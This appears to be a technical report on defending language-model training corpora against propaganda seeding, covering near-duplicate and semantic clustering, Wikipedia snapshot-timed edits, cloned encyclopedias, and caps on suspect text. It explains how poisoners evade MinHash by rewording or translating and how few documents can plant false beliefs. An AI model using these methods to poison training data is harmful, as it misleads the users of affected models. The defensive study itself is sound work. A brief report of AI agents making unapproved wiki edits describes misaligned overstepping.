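The detector in the worked example flags 20,465 hosts. At 15 minutes each, one person would need about 5,100 hours to review them, or roughly three years of full-time work. At the same flagging and review rates, one person would need about 44 years to review the flags from the 13.9-million-host graph that Badoni and colleagues used. Fifteen minutes may be too short, because Pereira's reviewers read at least five articles per site. Having two people judge each site independently, as Carragher and colleagues did, would double the work.

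Reviewing groups instead of single sites saves much more time. If the 475 malicious hosts belonged to five networks, a reviewer could make five decisions, each based on a network's shared evidence and a sample of its pages. The sample should include pages from the most weakly connected hosts, which are the most likely to have been grouped by accident. Many false alarms would also drop out, because hosts that share no rare trait with others don't form groups. The newspaper chains would remain, but the developer could record each one's owner and skip it in the next crawl.

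Reviewers need to see archived pages as well as the live site. In Carragher's sample of 200, 8% of the addresses were dead, 4% redirected to a newer domain and 2% had changed from misinformation to something else. Reviewers also need to read the site's language or have a reliable translation. Pravda publishes in 47 languages, and a developer whose reviewers read only the largest of them would have to rely on the detector alone for the rest. In small languages, it will probably have had few honest new sites to learn from.

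## Finding the same narrative in different words

A seeder can hide shared servers and account codes, or publish on other people's sites, but still has to repeat a claim for a model to learn it. A developer can therefore look for narrative clusters, groups of passages that tell the same story or make the same claim, whatever their wording. Most pipelines already search for near-duplicates, but this finds only passages that share wording.

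### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

The usual method, MinHash, cuts each document into shingles, which are overlapping runs of words. FineWeb's shingles are five words long. The similarity of two documents is the number of shingles they share divided by the total number of distinct shingles across the two.

For example, the sentence "Zelenskyy told the Belgian prime minister that Ukraine is running out of soldiers" has nine shingles. Adding "on Tuesday" after "minister" gives it eleven, five of which are also in the original. The two sentences have 15 distinct shingles between them, so their similarity is 5/15, or 0.33. In a 300-word article, the same insertion would leave a similarity of 0.97. But "Kyiv has almost no troops left, its president admitted to Belgium's leader" shares no shingles with the original, and an article reworded this thoroughly would have a similarity near zero at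 any length.

Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so MinHash gives each document a short signature. A hash function turns each of the document's shingles into a number, and the program keeps the smallest number. Two documents have the same smallest number only if it comes from a shingle they share, and the chance of that equals their similarity, s. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes repeating this with 112 hash functions and dividing the resulting numbers into 14 bands of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one band.

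With r numbers in each of b bands, one band matches with probability s^r, and all the bands fail to match with probability (1 − s^r)^b. Therefore

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

At a similarity of 0.75, for example, each of FineWeb's 14 bands matches with probability 0.75^8, or 0.10. None of them match 23% of the time, so the program catches 77% of pairs this similar. The table compares this setting with those in *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the model built on Dolma 3, and *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023).

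| Similarity | FineWeb (14 bands of 8) | Olmo 3 (26 bands of 11) | RefinedWeb (450 bands of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 92% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 67% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1% | 0.04% |
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 0.005% | almost 0 |

RefinedWeb's 9,000 numbers per document make the cutoff sharper, which helps catch close copies but makes looser ones even less likely to match. A developer could lower the cutoff by putting fewer numbers in each band, but this would also match more unrelated pages that share standard phrases.

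Even reprints that nobody tried to disguise can fall below the similarity cutoff. For *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022), assistants identified every reprinted article on the front pages of 973 American newspapers on four days between 1930 and 1974. Two printings of the same article had an average similarity of 0.23, because editors had shortened the text and scanning had added errors. FineWeb's setting would match about one in 9,000 pairs with that similarity. Web pages have no scanning errors, but language models can now vary the wording. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) concludes that models from Meta's Llama 3 family probably wrote French articles for Storm-1516, a pro-Russian campaign.

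### Copies that survive

FineWeb removes near-duplicates only within each of its 96 crawls, so a page that Common Crawl archives repeatedly can stay in the corpus once per crawl. Penedo and colleagues first tried removing duplicates across all the crawls, but this deleted up to 90% of the oldest crawls and barely improved the models. In a 2013 crawl, the text that remained was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and keyword lists. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. Deduplicating each crawl separately makes sense for general quality, but it leaves in place propaganda that is repeated from month to month.

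Other developers split the corpus for convenience. Olmo 3's pipeline removes exact copies everywhere, then divides the remaining 12.7 billion documents into 32 parts and searches each part separately for near-duplicates. If a network published twenty slightly different versions of a story and they fell into the parts at random, about 15 would survive. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper behind DCLM, reports that after one corpus was deduplicated in 16 parts, searching it as a whole would have removed another 45% of its documents. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a search across 99 crawls at once, so splitting is avoidable.

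Some pipelines give more weight to documents that have more copies. *FineWeb2* (2025) removes duplicates throughout each language, then samples a document more often if it had more copies, a step called rehydration. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) does the same for European Portuguese but caps the weight of very large clusters of duplicates. A page may have many copies because people found it useful or because a network copied its own pages. The Portuguese pipeline can also store each cluster's size and keep the copies, which preserves the evidence a developer needs to distinguish these cases.

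Rewording a text does not stop a model from learning from the repetition. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test for whether a passage was in a model's training text. The test's AUC was 0.90 when the model had trained on ten exact copies, and 0.87 when each copy had four changed tokens. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 texts and their translations and compared how each would change a model's parameters in training. In weak models, the effects of a text and its translation were no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts, but they became more alike as models became more capable. The eleven language versions of the Zelenskyy story might therefore reinforce one another in a large model, although the team did not test whether repetition makes a model more likely to accept a claim.

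### Grouping passages by meaning

A developer can find reworded copies by comparing their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists agree, with 1 as the highest score.

*Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, by Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric at Stanford, applied embeddings to 4,076 news sites. The system works as follows:

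1. It collects each site's new articles every day. Between January 2022 and July 2023 it collected 29 million.
2. It splits them into passages of at most 100 words, since one article often covers several matters. This produced 428 million passages.
3. A language model adapted to news text computes an embedding for each passage.
4. A clustering program puts each passage in the most similar existing cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is similar enough. Nobody has to know the number of stories in advance.
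5. The system discards every cluster in which one site supplied at least half the passages, because these are mostly page headers and authors' biographies.

The program groups passages with a cosine similarity of about 0.50 or more. The team chose that threshold using pairs of articles that people had graded for whether they covered the same story, and the method reached an F1 score of 0.793 on those pairs. The team ended up with 146,212 clusters, which it calls stories. In the 30 clusters it examined, 99.3% of the passages belonged in their cluster, but this check couldn't measure how many passages the program had wrongly left out.

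The clusters are broad. One contains 62,911 articles about the Republican presidential primary, and another contains 9,094 about government censorship and control. The invented phone call could end up among thousands of true reports about the front. A stricter cutoff might separate it, but would miss more of its reworded versions.

A developer looking for seeding would also need to change the fifth step. If the developer has grouped Pravda's subdomains as one source, the system will treat a story that only Pravda carries as a page header and discard it. The developer should set single-source clusters aside for inspection instead.

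The Stanford team then found the 338 supposedly local news sites described in the previous section by using network inference, which estimates who copies whom from the order in which sites publish the same stories. Registration records showed that they all used the registrar Epik, and the team found that one company, Metric Media, owned and ran them. But the sites largely repeated the same text, so the result doesn't show that the method would find a network that rewords each article. The team also worked from existing lists of news sites, so it would have missed a network that nobody had listed.

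### Matching stories across languages

Detecting a network like Pravda requires a method that recognises a story in translation. In *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings*, Hanley and Durumeric (2025) trained embeddings for 54 languages. The first quarter of the numbers in each embedding identifies an article's broad theme, the first half its topic, and the full set the particular story. Their program groups articles by theme, then subdivides each group by topic and story, which reduces the number of detailed comparisons.

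The program reached an F1 score of 0.795 when grouping news articles in ten languages by story, compared with 0.608 for BERTopic, a popular alternative, using the same embeddings. For the other languages, the team used machine translations of existing articles, which are probably easier to match than articles that local journalists wrote independently. Some languages also matched English much less closely than others. On a scale where 1 means that two languages' embeddings have the same structure, Portuguese scored 0.839 and Burmese 0.452. In a poorly matched language, a developer could miss both a campaign's translations and the independent local reports that would show a story to be true.

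### Semantic deduplication

Developers have begun to use embeddings to remove duplicates that MinHash misses, mainly to avoid wasting computation. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an English corpus from twelve years of Common Crawl. MinHash reduced 23.3 billion documents to 8.0 billion, and embeddings removed another 1.6 billion. Many of these were pages built from one template, such as salary calculators for each American state, or later captures of a page that had changed slightly. Small models trained on the cleaned text did better than those trained without this step.

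The method also flags many pairs of documents that aren't duplicates. GPT-4o judged that 37.5% of the pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more were not duplicates, and 85% of those between 0.90 and 0.92. To reduce these errors, the team gives a document 2 to 8 points for each close match, depending on the similarity, and removes it only if the total exceeds 10. The error rates fell to 28% and 44%. This kind of rule suits a defender fairly well, because it removes pages with dozens of close matches but keeps a page with only one chance lookalike.

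A developer can't simply copy these cutoffs, because similarity scores depend on the embedding model and the size of the corpus. The difference in models is one reason that 0.50 could work for the Stanford system while 0.90 was too low for this one. As for size, Kazdan and colleagues embedded 192 million educational web pages and found that each page's nearest neighbour became closer as they added pages. Beyond about 10 million pages, this happened faster than expected from smaller samples. A cutoff tuned on a sample could therefore flag many more innocent pages in the full corpus.

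Semantic deduplication can catch text that standard methods miss. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training text for reworded versions of programming test problems and found at least one for every problem in one of the tests. MinHash combined with a search for shared runs of 13 words would have removed at most 0.09% of the reworded versions they confirmed. But even above a cosine similarity of 0.8, only 60–85% of the matches were real, so the team had a language model check the candidates. A developer looking for repeated claims would need a similar check.

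Removing duplicates also doesn't settle which version to keep. A false story and its refutation share names, places and events, and may have very similar embeddings. If the program treats them as duplicates and keeps one at random, it could delete the refutation.

### Telling a claim from its refutation

Stance detection, which classifies a passage as for, against or neutral towards something, might separate the two. Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric ran it on 96.3 million pairs of passages and keywords, using a model with F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.85 on standard tests. The model classed 32% of articles on unreliable sites as anti-Ukraine, compared with 13% on reliable sites. The team then used each site's stances to predict whether it was unreliable, and was right 86% of the time. Labelling every site reliable would have been right about 75% of the time, because only a quarter were unreliable.

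Their system measures an article's attitude to a person or thing, such as Ukraine or Pfizer, but a developer needs to know its attitude to a claim. An article that presents the invented phone call as fact and one that debunks it may both be neutral towards Zelenskyy. A critical opinion piece would register as hostile even if everything in it were true. The team mentions earlier work on finding articles that contradict published fact-checks. That is closer to what a developer needs, but it only covers claims that somebody has already checked.

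*Mapping News Narratives Using LLMs and Narrative-Structured Text Embeddings* (Elfes, 2024) represents an article by who plays which part in it. A language model identifies six roles, including the character who wants something, the helper and the opponent, and each role is embedded separately. In 5,342 articles about Israel and Palestine, *The Washington Post* most often cast Hamas as the opponent, while Al Jazeera most often cast Israel. The method can therefore distinguish articles that tell different stories about the same topic, though the difference here came from ordinary editorial choices. Because a language model has to read every article in full, the method is better suited to clusters that already look suspicious than to a whole corpus.

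### True stories, wire reports and campaigns

A cluster shows that many sites told the same story, but they may have done so because it was true or because they all printed the same wire report from a news agency such as Reuters. *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable archive of 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, suggests using identical text on many sites to find coordinated operations and to study ordinary syndication.

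The most useful evidence would be the number of independent sources. When a bridge collapses, reporters quote different witnesses and officials. A wire report has a single source, but the agency is usually named and has a record that a developer can check. But the twenty Pravda sites all relied on one Belgian radio station. A language model could extract the source each article cites and count the distinct ones. Nobody seems to have tested this on a training corpus, and genuine scoops would score badly too.

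Methods for tracing a story to its origin have been tested more, but the results are unconvincing. The Stanford team's algorithm assumes that each site got a story from exactly one other site. It ranked yahoo.com as the most important supplier of stories, although Yahoo News mainly republishes other outlets' reports. The average delay before one site supposedly copied another was 38 days. News normally spreads much faster than that, which suggests that many clusters cover long-running subjects rather than single events.

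In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) provide the clearest evidence on timing. They added artificial campaigns to real posts from up to 195 Telegram channels covering the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran, and tested whether five kinds of detector could pick out each campaign's channels. Each campaign had 5 to 20 channels, which mixed ten ordinary posts a day with one or four that promoted an invented story. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

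| What the detector compares | Where it works best | AUC | Where it does worse | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | Posts with the same link | 1.00 | Posts without links | About 0.5 |
| Posting times | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Reworded posts with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without such names | 0.74–0.80 |
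| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

Timing is even less useful in a web archive, because the only date a developer can trust is the crawl date, which may be weeks after publication.

Comparing meanings worked well against busy campaigns, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. The Pravda sites should be at least as easy to find, because they publish almost nothing but the network's material. For the quiet campaigns, an AUC of 0.94 was misleading. An analyst checking the ten highest-scoring channels would have found at most one campaign channel, because some honest channels resembled one another more than the campaign's channels did.

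When Antonakaki and Ioannidis lowered the detector's threshold enough to catch 80% of the channels in the quietest campaign, it also flagged 17% of the genuine channels. It flagged 30% of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics and 29% of those collecting open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. In a different test, which compared wording during the war between Israel and Iran, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. The groups are small, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the genuine channels most likely to be flagged were those that relay the same agencies or echo one another. On the web, small news sites that depend on agency copy would probably be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

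The pair also ran campaigns inside a simulation in which a language model wrote the posts of ordinary channels. Every detector failed, because the simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones and the campaign no longer stood out. Real websites should vary more, since they use many different models and prompts, but the method may still become less reliable as AI-written text spreads.

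A developer could reduce these errors by using the infrastructure evidence from the previous section to group the hosts in each cluster by operator. The twenty Pravda sites would then count as one source, while a wire report in twenty independent newspapers would still have twenty publishers that each chose to print it. A newspaper chain would also count as one source, so the developer would still have to check whether the owner is open about its identity. No study has measured how many false alarms this combination of evidence would remove.

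### What clustering a whole corpus would cost

The Stanford system needed the equivalent of 12 days on one Nvidia A100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres, to cluster its 428 million passages. If a 100-word passage averages 130 tokens, FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would make about 115 billion passages, or 270 times as many. Splitting at paragraph breaks, as the Stanford system does, would produce more passages.

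If the number of clusters stays the same, clustering 270 times as many passages takes 270 times as long. But if a corpus 270 times as large also has 270 times as many stories, the program compares each passage with 270 times as many clusters, and the total work grows by a factor of about 73,000. Approximate search, which checks only the most promising clusters, should keep the increase well below that.

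Embedding the passages is a separate expense. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 260 gigabytes of text in about two days with an 8-billion-parameter embedding model on eight H100s, a faster type of GPU. FineWeb is about 60,000 gigabytes, at four bytes per token. The table assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Step | GPU-days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding with a large model | 3,700 | $180,000 |
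| Clustering, same number of clusters | 3,200 | $160,000 |
| Clustering, clusters grow with the corpus | 870,000 | $42 million |

Smaller embedding models would need much less compute. Silcock and colleagues embedded and clustered 10 million newspaper articles in under 12 hours on a single GPU, and Li and colleagues used a model with 300 million parameters on about 8 billion web documents. Both teams embedded whole documents rather than passages, which takes less compute but makes it easier to miss a false claim in one paragraph of a long page. With 768 two-byte numbers per passage, the embeddings would also take up about 177,000 gigabytes of storage, three times as much as the text.

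A developer can avoid most of this computation by clustering only news and current affairs. If these made up 5% of the corpus, clustering would take between 160 and 2,200 GPU-days under the same assumptions. For claims that fact-checkers have already identified, the developer can skip clustering and compare every passage directly with a list of those claims.

People would still have to examine the results. In 6,762 of the Stanford team's stories, unreliable sites had published more articles than either reliable sites or those with mixed ratings. At 15 minutes each, reviewing just those stories would take about 1,700 hours, whereas the 12 GPU-days of clustering would cost less than $600.

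## Protecting text taken from Wikipedia

Reputation scores, network detection and searches for repeated narratives give little protection against a seeder who edits Wikipedia. The site has an excellent reputation and no hidden operator, and a false sentence in one article doesn't have to appear anywhere else.

### A small source with a large influence

Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply only 0.04% of the tokens in Dolma 3's pretraining mix. The developers used Wikipedia more heavily in midtraining, a shorter stage near the end of base-model training. According to *Olmo 3*, artificial questions and answers based on Wikipedia made up 3% of that stage. A false sentence in an article could become several questions whose answers repeat it, during a stage when text can have an unusually large effect on the model.

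Other developers repeat the articles themselves. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the corpus, says developers commonly sample reference works more often than their size would suggest. One of its test mixes doubled Wikipedia's weight.

Wikipedia also affects which other pages enter a corpus. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an Arabic model whose developers used Wikipedia articles to train their quality classifiers. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how filters treat different kinds of website, tests one that was trained using pages cited by English Wikipedia as examples of good text. With a filter like that, an editor who adds a link to Wikipedia also adds a training example of good text. Link-based scores have a similar weakness if the developer makes Wikipedia a trusted seed. Not all developers use Wikipedia in these ways, though. Olmo 3's classifier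 learned from chatbot conversations and answers to questions instead.

### Edits timed before a snapshot

Developers usually download Wikipedia as a snapshot, a complete copy that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes on a regular schedule. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the copying followed a predictable order, so someone could change an article shortly before it was copied. Editors might undo the change within the hour, but it would remain in the snapshot and in every corpus built from that snapshot.

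The team used 18 months of reverts (edits that undo earlier ones) to estimate that a well-timed bad edit to English Wikipedia would get into the snapshot 6.5% of the time. They made no edits to test this. By their figures, a bad edit lasted about two and a half hours on average and snapshots came twice a month, so a snapshot would capture a bad edit made at a random time less than 1% of the time.

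Rate limits and bans would stop anyone from altering 6.5% of the encyclopedia. For a single article, the 6.5% estimate may be too low, because it allows only one attempt and assumes editors eventually catch every bad edit.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two fixes. Wikimedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which they calculated would protect 89.5% of articles from a bad edit of average duration. Or it could hold each snapshot for a while and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Wikimedia acknowledged the problem before the paper appeared, but it is unclear whether Wikimedia has changed its snapshots since.

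The makers of six image datasets responded by publishing hashes that let a downloader check each image against the original. The hashes protect against a different attack, in which someone buys an expired domain and replaces the images on it. A hash of a Wikipedia snapshot would only confirm that a developer had received the same copy as everyone else, including any bad edits.

### What a delay costs

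A developer can apply the second fix without Wikimedia's help, because Wikipedia publishes the edit history of its articles. Suppose 1,000 bad edits go live just before a snapshot, and editors would eventually revert all of them. The table uses the revert times that Carlini and colleagues measured on English Wikipedia.

| How long the developer waits for corrections | Bad edits left |
|---|---|
| No wait | 1,000 |
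| 5 minutes | 500 |
| 1 hour | 320 |
| 1 day | 100 |

Waiting a day removes 90% of the bad edits and makes the text one day older, which matters little for a corpus that takes months to assemble. Dolma 3's Wikipedia text dates from March 2023, 21 months before the end of its web data. Age alone did not protect that text, because a snapshot keeps any bad edits present when it was taken. The developer also has to check what editors reverted afterwards.

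A simpler rule is to take the latest version of each article that stood unchanged for a full day, but this can produce much older text. If an article receives four edits a day at random times, a full day without an edit comes about once every two weeks. At eight edits a day, it comes about once a year. The rule would therefore give the developer very old versions of articles about wars and elections, which propagandists are most likely to target. Holding the snapshot and applying corrections avoids this.

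### Judging passages by their history

Another option is to keep only passages that appear in two consecutive snapshots. If a timed edit has a 6.5% chance of entering one snapshot, it has a 0.4% chance of entering both, provided the two attempts are independent. They may not be, because an article that nobody watches is an easy target both times. This would also delay accurate new passages until the next snapshot.

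The developer could go further and weight each passage by how many different editors have worked on the surrounding text since it was added and left the passage alone. This would be a better measure of survival than days, since a hoax can sit for years in an article that nobody reads. It would favour well-tested passages in busy articles, but a new article would start with no record, much like a new website in a link graph.

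Vandalism scores, which estimate how likely an edit is to be damaging, can help screen recent changes. They should work best on insults and deleted paragraphs and worst on politely worded additions with footnotes. Page protection, which limits who may edit a page, is ambiguous evidence because it keeps out new accounts, but editors often apply it when people are fighting over the page. Protection also wouldn't keep out experienced editors who misapply the site's policies to get their own side presented more favourably, a problem that editors of articles about the war in Ukraine described in interviews for *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024).

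### Links to the Pravda network

Wikipedia pages have cited Pravda network articles as sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, published with CheckFirst in March 2025, counted 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links, Ukrainian 580 and English 133. The editions in Bashkir and Tatar, which are minority languages in Russia, had 28 and 25, more than the German or Polish editions.

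Editors looking for local news about the war may have added the links because they found Pravda's pages first. DFRLab suggests that somebody placed the links strategically, but its findings fit this explanation at least as well. Most of the links led to crimea-news.com, the network's oldest site, which resembles a regional news outlet. Many of the Ukrainian articles listed Russian military losses and used words such as "invasion", which a pro-Kremlin editor would probably avoid. If editors did add the links this way, the problem is sourcing rather than infiltration, though a careless link can still bring in a false claim.

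It is unclear how many of these links editors have removed. Their past efforts against similar sites had uneven results. In December 2019, English Wikipedia banned the pro-Kremlin outlets SouthFront and News Front on one editor's proposal, and editors then removed most links to them, according to European-Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles*. Other editions did less. The encyclopedia article *Wikipedia and the Russo-Ukrainian war* cites an April 2022 count that found those two outlets and two others in at least 625 articles, including 136 in Russian, 70 in Arabic and 52 in Spanish.

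A developer can do this cleaning independently by filtering Wikipedia's text according to the sources it cites. English Wikipedia's editors maintain lists of blacklisted and deprecated sites that could help. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, the software rejects any edit that links to a blacklisted site, but editors can still link to a deprecated one, which the community merely considers unreliable. The deprecated sources on the *Perennial sources list* include Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media, but also *The Sun* and Newsmax, so using the whole list also means adopting the editors' judgements about British tabloids and American politics.

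The filter has to run early, because pipelines usually strip out footnotes along with Wikipedia's other markup. It should also work on individual sentences. The developer could drop a sentence if a Pravda page is its only source, and keep the rest of the article. Deleting all 1,672 articles with a Pravda link would barely change the size of a corpus, but it would remove a good deal of accurate Ukrainian text about the war.

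### Smaller language editions

Carlini and colleagues repeated their estimate for 35 other language editions and found 22 of them easier to alter than the English edition. The median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. A few small editions had very low estimates, partly because the method gives more conservative results where edits are rare. Developers of multilingual models also tend to depend more on Wikipedia because they have less other text.

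Using the same delay for every edition would therefore be a mistake. The 24-hour revert rate in the table comes from English Wikipedia, and the handful of active editors on a small edition may take weeks to correct the same error. A developer can measure revert times in each edition and set the delay accordingly. Copying articles in random order would also help less in a small edition, because copying takes less time and a bad edit could easily outlast the whole process.

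### Patient, polite and coordinated editing

These time-based defences all rely on editors eventually removing bad text, but a patient editor may write text that nobody reverts. ISD's *Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (2022), written with the technology company CASM, examined 86 editors whom Wikipedia had blocked for breaking its rules. According to Euromaidan Press' *A network of shadowy editors promoted Russian narratives about Ukraine war* (2022), these editors reworded sentences to make Western accounts seem less objective and Kremlin accounts more so, added background that favoured Russia's version of history, and inserted Kremlin press releases and links to state media.

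The ISD team looked for suspicious edits by searching for links to state media, which is essentially the source filter described above. This filter would miss a wording change that adds no source. Mezha (2022) notes that the report acknowledges how hard it is to prove coordination between the blocked editors. The study also began with editors Wikipedia had already caught, so it can't show how many others escaped notice.

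People can make biased edits to Wikipedia without coordinating. The editors interviewed for *Wikipedia in Wartime* saw no conclusive evidence of a state-backed operation in the articles they maintained. But in June 2019, Russian Wikipedia blocked a group of 12 editors for working together to introduce pro-government bias, according to the encyclopedia article *Russian web brigades*.

Croatian Wikipedia is the best-documented case in a smaller edition. A group of nationalist administrators controlled it for about a decade, until 2020, and played down the crimes of Croatia's fascist wartime regime. They could block editors who objected. Weighting text by how long it survives would do harm in an edition like this, because the passages the group defended would last longest and receive the most weight.

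A better test is to compare the article with its counterparts in other languages. If the Croatian article on a wartime camp contradicts the English, German and Serbian ones about who died there, a person should look at it. The comparison will also flag honest differences of perspective, and it can't help with local subjects that only one edition covers. When an edition is plainly under one group's control, the developer could exclude its articles on history and politics and keep those on chemistry or football.

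AI could make patient editing easier, since a model can produce any amount of polite, well-formatted text. The most recent documented incident was fairly harmless. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that Wikimedia found unapproved edits by AI agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Almost all were tests, and none were on pages that general readers see. The incident doesn't show how many articles people now write with AI, which is hard to measure because detectors miss reworded text.

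### Imitation encyclopedias

A seeder who can't make a change last in Wikipedia can copy the encyclopedia and change the copy. Ruwiki, a Russian site that began in 2023, openly copied Wikipedia's articles and altered those on subjects that matter to the Kremlin. It now calls the 2022 massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha a "provocation". IBTimes UK's *The Blue Footnote Illusion* (2026), which reads like advertising, presents Ruwiki's closed, editor-checked model as a way to make AI answers verifiable. A developer can easily exclude Ruwiki by its web address.

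Hidden copies are harder to exclude. In 2026 reporters obtained dozens of internal files that point to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under American, British and EU sanctions for its work on Kremlin influence campaigns. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, describes plans for two encyclopedias. According to a planning document from January, the German one already had 200,000 pages. Each month, its operators were to edit 100 articles and use them to "train" six AI platforms. A proposal from April described an Armenian site "cloned" from Wikipedia, with Russia-friendly material in the most-read pages.

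The files are probably genuine. Bloomberg used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the operation's screenshots had existed, almost all at one Russian IP address. The operation's results are less certain. The figure of 200,000 pages comes from the planners, who had a reason to impress their funders, and the document doesn't name the German site. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) adds that many of the files have no clear author, so some of the plans may have come from the Russian presidential administration instead of the SDA.

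Bloomberg also found three real sites with Russian-language pages about Armenia copied from Wikipedia. The copy on one site left out Wikipedia's references to the break-up of the Soviet Union. The sites dated from January, three months before the proposal, so they may belong to an earlier stage of the project or to a different one. Websites run by a group that works with the SDA credited images to one of the three sites, which makes a connection likely. The company hosting the three sites suspended them on 9 June, two days after Armenia's election.

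Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told Bloomberg that copies of Wikipedia rarely last because they lack the editors to keep them up to date. Few people will probably read them, but they could still end up in a developer's training data. A crawl can include a site with no readers and outdated articles, and Common Crawl may have archived the pages before the host suspended them.

Standard filters handle this problem poorly. A quality classifier trained on Wikipedia will give a copy of Wikipedia a high score. Deduplication should detect a lightly edited copy, but it may keep the wrong version. When Olmo 3's pipeline finds near-duplicates, it keeps the one with the latest crawl date, which could be the clone. More often, the clone and the original would fall into different parts of the divided corpus, and both would survive.

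A developer could instead use Wikipedia's edit history to find the clones. Many innocent sites republish Wikipedia, and most of their pages should match some past version of the article almost exactly. If a page matches except for a few sentences that appear in no version, somebody has rewritten it. Those sentences show what the operator wanted to change, and the same changes may turn up on other sites. Nobody appears to have tested this method on a training corpus. It would also flag harmless rewrites, such as simplified articles for schools, so a person would need to read the changed sentences before excluding a site.

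## Choosing what to do with suspect text

Reputation scores, network detection and narrative clusters flag suspect text, but many of the flags are wrong. A developer can act on a flag without deleting anything. The table lists the main responses, roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Response | What happens to the text | Cost if the text is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Label the source | The model trains on the text together with its web address | Small, unless the label leads the model to learn less from an honest site |
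| Delay | Pages from a new host wait until the host has a history | The site's text misses at least one corpus |
| Cap | Only a fixed number of pages per narrative cluster or operator stay in | Widely covered events and large publishers lose most of their text |
| Downweight | The model trains on the source less often | The model learns the site's facts less reliably |
| Strip comments | The article stays and the comments go | Readers' corrections and practical advice disappear |
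| Send to a person | The text waits for a decision | Reviewers' time, and mistakes in languages they read poorly |
| Remove | The text never enters the corpus | The model loses everything on the site, including facts found nowhere else |

Human review comes late in the list because the text usually stays out of the corpus while it waits.

### Delays and caps

Delaying the use of pages from new domains gives investigators time to expose a campaign. The Pravda network's operator registered four of its main domains in June 2023, and VIGINUM exposed them in February 2024, so an eight-month delay would have been just long enough. If the developer stores the delayed pages, the next corpus can still include those from an honest site that started on the same day. But a delay doesn't stop a seeder who waits or who buys an old domain.

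Caps work on campaigns of any age. If a campaign's 40,000 pages all fall into one narrative cluster and the developer keeps at most 50 pages per cluster, only 0.125% of the campaign's pages remain. But the same cap would also cut coverage of a real event from 3,000 articles, each from a different outlet, to 50, a loss of 98%. Counting operators as well as pages avoids most of this loss. In the table, the 3,000 outlets belong to 1,000 owners with three outlets each.

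| Rule | Campaign pages kept | Event pages kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50 pages per cluster | 50 | 50 |
| 5 pages per operator in each cluster | 5 | 3,000 |
| The same, if the developer mistakes the campaign for 100 operators | 500 | 3,000 |

A cap on each cluster does little against a network that covers many stories. If Pravda's 6.8 million articles from 2025 formed 100,000 clusters of 68, a cap of 50 would leave 5 million articles. The developer therefore also needs to cap each operator's total.

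Which pages the developer keeps also matters. If the campaign's cluster includes 400 fact-checks, a random sample of 50 pages has about a 60% chance of including none of them. The developer should set refutations aside before applying the cap.

Nobody knows how low a cap has to be. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on documents that treated a false claim as true. The model usually began to accept the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but these made up half the text in a short extra round of training, so the number in pretraining could be very different. For more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well. A developer who trains on the same text several times should therefore count the repeats towards the cap.

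No cap can make a campaign's claims a minority view if nobody else covers the subject. Lu and Zhang found a similar limit in their news-searching system when they had it make a separate forecast from each article and take the median. Using the median neutralised one fabricated article, but five still reversed at least 40% of the forecasts because they outnumbered the genuine articles.

### Removing comments

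Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction programs could strip comments or filter them separately from the article. In their count, 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress, so a program that recognised its standard layouts would cover most cases. They also suggest downweighting pages that accept comments without an account, but this would downweight an article because of its comment form. Finally, they suggest flagging comments that appear between one crawl and the next. This would flag many genuine comments, since those also arrive after publication.

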